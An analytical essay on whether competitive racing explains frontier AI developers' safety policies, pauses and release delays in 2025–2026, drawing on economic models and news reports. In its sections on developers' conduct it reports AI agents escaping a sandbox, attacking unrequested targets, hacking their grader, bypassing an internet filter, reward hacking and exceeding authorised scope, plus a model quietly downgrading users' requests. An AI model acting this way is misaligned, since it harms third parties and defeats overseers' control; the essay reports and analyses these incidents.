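Cutting the delay in news from 3 units to 1 makes matters worse. With quicker news, a firm loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both wait for proof, neither stops. News must be quicker still before a firm gains by stopping first and relying on a reasonable rival to follow. No one has measured the hazard or the trust between real developers, so these delays are not forecasts, but they are a reason to doubt that every step towards openness slows a race.

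### Customers who pay for safety

A developer may also invest in safety because its customers want it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one developer supplies a model to several businesses, and only those businesses compete with each other. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice and damage the agencies' reputations. Each agency can train the model further on its own data, or pay the developer more for a model that is safer to begin with.

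The developer has more incentive to improve its model's safety when more agencies use it, because one improvement serves all of them. Suppose a unit of safety data costs 1, whoever collects it. An agency's own data suits its business better, so suppose n units from the developer replace only √n units of the agency's own. Suppose also that the agencies pay a flat fee, and the developer can bargain for half of what each one saves. With 8 agencies, the developer collects half of 8√n, or 4√n, and spends n. The difference is greatest when n is 4. With 16 agencies, the developer collects 8√n, and the difference is greatest when n is 16.

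A developer with twice as many agencies as customers therefore invests four times as much in safety, but the chatbots are not necessarily safer. The agencies add only enough safety work to reach the level they want, so they do less when the developer does more. That level falls as more agencies enter, because each has fewer sales and so saves less by preventing accidents. Total safety rises with the number of agencies only once the developer alone provides more than the agencies want.

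The developer also does too little even to maximise the industry's profit. If it could collect everything the 8 agencies save, it would choose an n of 16 instead of 4. The agencies err the other way, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from the others. With 8 agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's costs is worth 3.3 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry. Competition can therefore lead the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise joint profits, while the developer still spends too little.

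The paper covers only frequent, smaller failures that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid bad legal advice, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hurt its rivals and everyone else just as much.

The travel agencies represent only one of the groups of buyers that CNAS compared, businesses that lose money when a product fails. A consumer using a free chatbot has less at stake in each conversation and no contract to negotiate. A government may insist on protection for its secrets but care little whether the model gives other users bad advice. Two developers under equal pressure from each other could therefore invest in different kinds of safety if they sell to different buyers. When a developer uses a model only for its own research, there is no outside customer to demand safety.

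### Liability and the timing of release

Askell and colleagues count market forces and liability law among the ordinary reasons why companies make safe products. Reputation works only if customers find out about a failure and can tell who caused it. Liability can cover harm to people who never bought the product, which reduces the hazard externality, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Neither reputation nor liability does much to deter a developer from risking a disaster whose damages would be many times what it owns.

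Liability can still affect when a developer releases a product. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it for one period first. If a firm releases a faulty system, it pays for the harm and withdraws the product. If it releases a safe system while its rival waits, it keeps more than half of the market after the rival enters.

Suppose both systems work the same way, so either both are safe or both are faulty, and the chance of a fault is 20 percent. A safe system that serves the whole market earns 1 per period, while a faulty one costs its seller 5. A firm that releases alone now can expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, since (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2. If both release now, they split the market and the expected loss. Testing catches every fault in the first three rows below and 85 percent of faults in the last.

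| Early firm's later market share | Both release now | Release now, rival waits | Wait, rival releases now | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | Both wait or both release now |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 | Both release now |
| 55%, weaker test | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 | Both wait |

The figures are each firm's expected profit over the two periods. At 80 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early although each would earn more if both waited. At 60 percent the head start is worth too little, so both wait. At 70 percent each firm does best by copying its rival. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to the "fear of missing out".

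The last row shows the opposite mistake. Both firms would earn more if they released now, because they would learn from the market what the test might miss. But each would rather let its rival take the risk of releasing first and learn from the result, so both wait. Competition causes this delay, which a single owner of both firms would avoid. The delay is good for the public only if the harm from an early failure would outweigh the benefits of earlier use.

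Greater liability can remove the bad outcome in the 70 percent row. If a faulty system costs its seller 6 instead of 5, a firm whose rival releases gets 0.20 by releasing too and 0.24 by waiting. Waiting is then better whatever the rival does.

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability would make the best release time for the firms as a group the same as the best time for society. A seller should pay D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is what consumers gain for each 1 of profit. If a faulty system does harm of 20 and consumers gain 3 for each 1 of profit, the seller should pay 5. Charging the full 20 would hold back useful products, because the seller would bear all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. Even the right amount of liability does not stop the race at 80 percent, where each firm still releases early although the firms would do better as a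 group if they waited.

In the model, a developer can withdraw a faulty system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

### What decides between two equilibria

In the 70 percent row, even someone who knew everything about the market, including the number of firms, their profits, the danger and the value of a head start, could not predict whether the firms would release early. The same is true of the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In these cases competition can lead to either of two equilibria, a race or restraint, so competition alone does not explain why the firms ended up in one rather than the other.

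Expectations could decide whether firms wait. If each firm believes the other will wait, waiting is best for both, and the belief proves correct. Some developers have described their position in roughly these terms. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

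If the 70 percent row describes their situation, enforcement matters less than Amodei suggested, because neither firm gains by breaking the agreement once it is confident that the other will wait. In the 80 percent row, a firm that breaks the agreement gets 0.44 instead of 0.40, so a promise alone is not enough. The two executives' statements fit both cases, since firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer joint restraint to a race. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know whether either company would keep its promise to pause if the other was pausing.

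A government could also set a date before which no developer may release a certain kind of system. In a market like the 70 percent row, announcing the rule might be enough, because each firm would then know what to expect of the other. In a market like the 80 percent row, the rule would need inspections and a penalty worth more than 0.04 to work.

Economists can reply that a model can explain which equilibrium firms reach. *Racing to Ruin* partly does this. When each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other is rational, backward reasoning rules out an endless race. When firms doubt each other, the model shows how much trust makes stopping possible and the higher level of trust that rules out an endless race. It can therefore predict different outcomes for two markets with the same firms and profits but different levels of trust, which makes trust another measurable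 cause.

This reply partly succeeds. At intermediate levels of trust, both stopping and racing remain equilibria, so the model again gives no single prediction. The model also takes the initial level of trust as given. A larger model could derive trust from past behaviour, but it would need a starting belief about how a rival behaves before the rival has a record. For actual developers, that belief may come from factors that no market model includes, such as whether the founders of two companies once worked together and why they parted.

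## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

A developer facing competition may still be cautious if it is far enough ahead to do so without being overtaken, or if it expects its rivals to hold back too. A cautious decision is therefore evidence against competition as an explanation only when neither condition holds. Competition explains a careless decision only if the developer would have been more careful without rivals, which outsiders can rarely observe. The most direct evidence comes from two cases in which developers wrote provisions about their rivals' behaviour into their own safety rules.

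### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, the company sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and sets out the safeguards each level requires. One clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, which in this context means lowering them, if it meets four conditions:

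- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. OpenAI's stated reason for it is that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That reason would hold even for a developer with no interest in profit. In a race model, developers also have a commercial reason, because strict safeguards lose them sales when a competitor does without them. The clause is consistent with both reasons, although OpenAI itself refers to competition when it says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

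The last condition limits such a race. If every developer followed the same clause, none could lower its safeguards first, because each would have to stay stricter than the rival it was reacting to. But a single developer without the clause could release a dangerous system with weak safeguards, and the others could then lower theirs to just above that level. The clause doesn't affect OpenAI's safeguards until a rival releases such a system.

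Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously barred itself from training models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. In a footnote to version 2, from October 2024, it had said that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that under the new version, Anthropic promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* reports that Anthropic will not pause if a competitor has released a comparable or better model.

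This is close to the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. Anthropic also reasoned similarly. In a later report, which Fudan University summarises, the company argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Gan's calculation supports a weaker version of this claim, because in his baseline, restraint by one of three developers still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

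Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original pledge, so something else must have changed. The pledge may have become harder to keep. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger is easy to keep while no model is near that level, and in February Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, its most capable model so far. Dropping the pledge was also a commercial risk, because it had been a big part of the company's pitch to businesses and consumers, as Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points out. Engadget also notes that the change came on the day news broke that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. That pressure may have affected the timing, but it doesn't explain why a delay now depends on whether Anthropic is leading.

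### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos but did not offer it to the public. It released a public version on 9 June, which rejected or downgraded some requests because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* presents the weakened pledge and the withheld model as parts of a paradox.

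The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic was ahead. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The simplest race model would have predicted a general release as soon as Mythos could earn money. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will give up part of its lead for safety, and Anthropic's new policy also allowed for delays only when the company was leading. However, the evidence for the lead and its loss is Amodei's own statement, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

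Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other precautions the company took that spring. In February it discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the assigned task. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

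Those choices took time, but many of their benefits went to Anthropic. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. Better security also makes it harder for rivals to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, which Anthropic paid to develop. A profit-seeking developer under heavy competitive pressure would pay for some of this work. Precautions that mainly benefit outsiders are stronger evidence of a motive other than profit.

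### The pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. No one was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

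OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing the release of a different model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer has slowed one of its own models for this reason. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, although smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

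OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's pause, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company was partly following a rule it had written 16 months earlier. It could have changed the rule, as Anthropic had changed its own in February, and it was already rewriting the framework at the time. Competition does not explain why Anthropic loosened its rule before a pause while OpenAI paused first.

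The pause delayed OpenAI's flagship model while Anthropic kept selling its own. Since OpenAI had no obvious lead to give up, a race model would have predicted a pause only if OpenAI expected Anthropic to hold back too. OpenAI had little public reason to expect that. Anthropic had said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

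The two companies' conduct differed less than their announcements did. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models during the previous month, and had stopped training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. So it was probably already pausing some work when it said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary. The company told Axios that it wanted to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

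OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the decision to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked it to incidents during the summer. This pause was broader than the first. OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause probably also cost more than the first, because the company set no end date. A race model would have predicted a narrow repair and a quick restart, especially after the delays in August.

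A few days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision left OpenAI without a new product for some weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. The race account would have predicted a release on schedule with whatever safeguards were ready. But a business that lets an AI agent into its files and accounts will not want one that exceeds its instructions, so concern for customers could have led to the same decision.

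### Did a warning shot deter anyone?

Tan predicts that an accident that does not end civilisation will not deter developers, because a shared catastrophe harms a developer equally whether it leads or follows. After July, two developers interrupted their work, and OpenAI gave the accident as a reason. In September Amodei said the whole industry should slow down, both because of the accident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. If Tan's prediction means that accidents leave developers' behaviour unchanged, it was wrong in this case.

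Unlike the accidents in Tan's argument, the incident happened at one company, which had to answer for it, and OpenAI learned something from it about its own safeguards in particular. In the earlier example, a player who thinks both systems are 80 percent likely to be safe deploys if the prize is worth more than 10. If an accident lowers the player's confidence in its own system to 75 percent but doesn't change its view of the rival's, the prize has to be worth more than about 17. Embarrassing news about a player's own system therefore deters it more than general news about the danger of AI.

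Anthropic's response is harder to reconcile with Tan's argument, since the accident was not its own. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic therefore also knew of problems with its own safeguards by the time it paused.

The pauses did not end the race. OpenAI began releasing Astra within a month of saying it would slow down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with a weaker version of Tan's claim, that small accidents interrupt a race without stopping it.

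### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models.

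Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic led OpenAI by only three points on Artificial Analysis's index that month. A race model would not have predicted a long voluntary delay by a company with such a narrow lead and no promise of restraint from its rivals.

Some critics reply that the delay is too short for a developer to lose its lead. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of a developer's expected earnings, as in Gan's baseline, arriving six weeks late would cost about 3.5 percent, but arriving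 two or three days late would cost only about 0.2 percent. These figures rest on Gan's assumptions and only illustrate how much the cost depends on what slows down.

Another part of the announcement could slow Anthropic more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In Lifland's model, following this rule throughout the period in which AI automates AI research would set the company back about two weeks in fully automating that research and four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even this hopelessly inadequate, because he thinks the company should stop. His criticism is about how much the rule improves safety, not how much it slows Anthropic.

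The company also gave up some sales and internal use. It postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further. Neither article estimates how much these choices cost the company.

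Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for 11 days, rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors could also have already read about the delay in the company's October prospectus, which listed it among the risks to the business.

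That earlier disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or could observe the new start date. OpenAI therefore could not check whether Anthropic had delayed anything, which weakens the effect on rivals.

### Why caution may pay

A pause can be profitable if carelessness costs a developer more than releasing a model late. Liability is one such cost, because a company can sue if a developer's agent breaks into its systems. In Choi and colleagues' model, higher liability can make waiting the better choice. The Hugging Face attack did too little damage for compensation alone to justify weeks of lost training, though fear of paying for a worse attack might have. Amodei wants developers to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care but doesn't think liability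 is enough by itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

Customers can reward or punish caution. Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart after the company refused the Pentagon's demands, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. In June, however, Anthropic faced a backlash when the public version of Mythos quietly downgraded some requests, and it promised to tell users when this happened. These safeguards interfered with users' own work, which refusing the Pentagon had not done. Downloads are a poor measure of what Anthropic gained from the refusal, since it charges for usage.

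Reputation may matter more in hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of a letter in which AI employees called for pacing. OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety, competition for staff pushes developers towards caution and works against the pressure to move fast for customers.

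When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they think it will help them get the job. Amodei gives no figures, so it is hard to know how many of his rivals' decisions this feedback explains.

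The evidence from staff modifies the explanation based on competition but does not refute it. A developer that pauses to keep its researchers is still responding to a market, in this case the one for labor. But someone using a race model that includes only the prize for arriving first would mistake such a pause for an act of conscience.

### Developers in the same market

If competition for first place fully explained safety decisions, developers in similar positions would behave alike. Scores on the AI Safety Index partly follow developers' positions. In summer 2026 Anthropic scored highest for safety, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in November the same three companies ranked in the same order for model capability. This is what one would expect if being ahead lets a developer do more for safety. However, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and a developer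 with strong models may also have more money for safety staff.

The order fits less well with how much each company depends on AI sales. Google can rely on income from its older businesses, so it seems to have less to lose by being careful than Anthropic and OpenAI do, yet it scored lower than both. Google may feel more pressure than this suggests if it fears that AI will replace its search engine. Demand from business customers could explain part of Anthropic's higher score.

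Developers also disagree about whether the industry should slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The heads of four rivals, including xAI, had endorsed pacing AI development that month.

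In a prisoner's dilemma between equals, every developer should welcome a rule that slows them all. But a developer that is behind has a reason to object, because a common pace could preserve the leaders' advantage. That would explain Meta's view, but xAI was also behind and its owner took the opposite position. xAI also received an F on the safety index, so a developer can have an owner who supports pacing and still score poorly on safety practice. Zuckerberg may believe that the danger is smaller or that each company can manage it alone. A race model takes such beliefs as inputs, so it cannot explain why two trailing competitors hold different ones.

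### An experiment on falling behind

Outsiders cannot remove the competition between real developers, so researchers have used games played for money. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time, or had no partner to finish with. Participants played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology.

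In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development and could see the other's earlier choices. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end received a prize of 100 units, and the two shared it if they were level.

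A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The temptation to take some risk was strong in all three treatments. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the expected prize is 90, compared with 50 each for two players who always choose Safe.

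Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. In a figure caption, they say that Unsafe play was less common at 10 percent than at the higher risks, but their regressions and discussion indicate that it was more common.

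The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their planned tests had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of about 2.3. In a model that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the effect was much smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

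The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one of the two full regressions. That result was barely significant, and the other regression found no significant association. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was associated with higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

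All participants faced one rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how competition affects safety, which would have required some participants to play without a rival or for a smaller prize. The researchers' recommendation that policy should reduce competitive pressure may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from any comparison they made. The game also leaves out the hazard externality, because an unsafe player endangers only itself. The result is mainly useful as a hypothesis about frontier developers: a company may become less careful after a rival does, even if its own view of the danger stays the same.

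### Predictions and outcomes

The predictions below come from a race for first place between developers that cannot rely on one another's restraint.

| Decision | What the race account predicts | What happened | Rival or additional explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Safeguards fall when a rival does without them | OpenAI may lower its safeguards but must stay stricter than the rival | Safeguards achieve less once a rival has created the same danger |
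| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | A developer without a lead will not promise to pause alone | Anthropic kept a promise to delay only for times when it leads | Pentagon pressure; a new view of what a lone pause can achieve |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Early general release, unless the developer has a lead to spend | A public version came out in June, at the cost of part of a lead, according to Amodei | Fear of misuse; company purpose |
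| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | No pause while the main rival says it needs none | Two weeks without some training; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's own written rule; the accident; pressure from staff |
| Anthropic's pauses, August 2026 | Repairs without a halt to training | Several weeks without higher-risk training; most had resumed by 31 August | Incidents involving its own models; pressure from staff |
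| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | A narrow repair and a quick restart | A broader pause with no announced end | Repeated failures to contain its agents |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release on schedule | No public release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Businesses do not want agents that exceed their instructions |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Little or no delay by a developer with a narrow lead | At least six weeks, while other research continued | Protection of its own weights; a small loss of time; company purpose |

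## How much choice competition leaves a developer

A company's purpose may explain several decisions that we would not expect from a developer racing for first place, but only if more than one option would have kept the developer in business. An old argument in economics is that markets often leave firms only one such option, whatever their managers want.

### The selection argument

The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling later, although none of them planned their route. Alchian thought that firms, similarly, cannot know in advance which choice will be most profitable, but those that lose money close and others copy those that succeed. An observer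 can therefore predict what the surviving firms do from what the market rewards, without knowing their motives.

In Alchian's account, a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest profit possible. In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they maximised profit because those that don't will disappear. Suppose a company could make a profit of 10 but gives up 3 for safety. The remaining 7 is enough to survive in Alchian's account but not in Friedman's. The company will disappear only if a rival that keeps the extra 3 can use the money to drive it out of the market.

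Applied to AI, the argument is that developers' dependence on funders limits their choices. Staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can fund it. If these funders suspected that a developer might withhold a finished model for altruistic reasons, they would back a different developer. A company that cares about safety must therefore act like one that cares only about profit, or lose the funding it needs to compete.

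The best evidence that a developer's supplier and staff can overrule its board is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent, which had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. It is less clear that a supplier and staff would also overrule a decision to pause training of a dangerous model, because OpenAI's board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not asked anyone to stop training.

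Selection can also favour careful developers, who will survive if customers, courts or scarce employees reward caution. In Alchian's example, travellers choose roads at random and only those on the road with petrol keep going, so moving the petrol to another road would change which travellers continue.

### Markets with one exit

In *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972), the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis called a situation "single-exit" if its constraints are so tight that any actor who wants to survive must make the same choice, whatever their other motives. His main example was a seller in a perfectly competitive market. Suppose wheat sells for 100 a tonne, and the cheapest way to grow it costs 100, including an ordinary return on the farmer's money. A farmer who spends another 2 a tonne on keeping fertiliser out of the river loses 2 a tonne and eventually has to sell the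 farm. We can predict that the surviving farms will not spend the 2, however much the farmers care about the river.

Now suppose one farmer grows a variety nobody else has and earns 30 a tonne above costs. The farmer can spend 2 or 20 on the river and still be in business next year. To predict the choice, we would have to know something about the farmer. Latsis thought markets with only a few sellers are usually like this, and that economists studying them needed to look at how firms actually make decisions.

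In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn drew the related conclusion that explanations based on rational choice work best where the setting narrows what people can do, because the explanation then depends on the setting and not on anyone's psychology. This is why the theory of the firm is more convincing than the theory of the consumer. A firm in a competitive market will go out of business if it keeps buying the wrong machines, but a shopper buying cereal faces no such pressure to choose well.

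### How tight the frontier market is

The market for frontier AI has few sellers, so it looks much more like the second farmer's market than the first's. In March 2026 ChatGPT had about 50 percent of visits to the leading AI platforms, Google's Gemini 22 percent and Claude about 10, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO*. ChatGPT's share had been 66 percent the previous July. The drop hurt OpenAI less than charging 2 percent too much would have hurt a wheat farmer, and OpenAI remained one of the strongest companies in the industry.

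Customers also do not treat the products as interchangeable. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Claude led the market for business use with a 32 percent share, while ChatGPT dominated personal use. A business that has built its software around one model cannot switch as easily as a miller can buy grain from another farm, although some of Anthropic's customers do not have long-term contracts.

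Investors have tolerated heavy losses. Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express, and investors gave it more money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held 80 percent of that in cash. Some rivals can rely on a rich owner instead. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion from its stock market listing in June.

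The narrow gaps between the leading developers leave them less choice, because one that slows down may soon be overtaken. How much choice a developer has therefore depends on its goal. There are many ways to stay in business, fewer to remain among the top three, and perhaps only one or two to be first.

If Anthropic had delayed for six weeks and lost every customer for that time, which is far worse than anything likely, it would have used up little more than 3 percent of its money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion on 30 September. The listing and a private share sale in November added about $105 billion, for a total of roughly $237 billion. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of revenue come to about $7.8 billion.

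Anthropic could afford many short delays, but it could not afford to stop growing for years, because it has to grow to pay for what it has already ordered. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $68 billion a year, so those payments alone would take all of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

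Anthropic's suppliers have some of the leverage that the AI version of the selection argument attributes to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell their own AI models, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own products. But Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so they would lose a great deal by ruining it. Many of the contracts also oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers, so suppliers with such contracts would still be paid during a pause, as long as Anthropic stayed solvent. The pressure on Anthropic comes from having to keep paying while the chips do less useful work.

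### What investors accepted

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The listing tested whether investors would refuse to fund a company that may put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic had told them that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the stock lower because the company must balance their interests against its public purpose.

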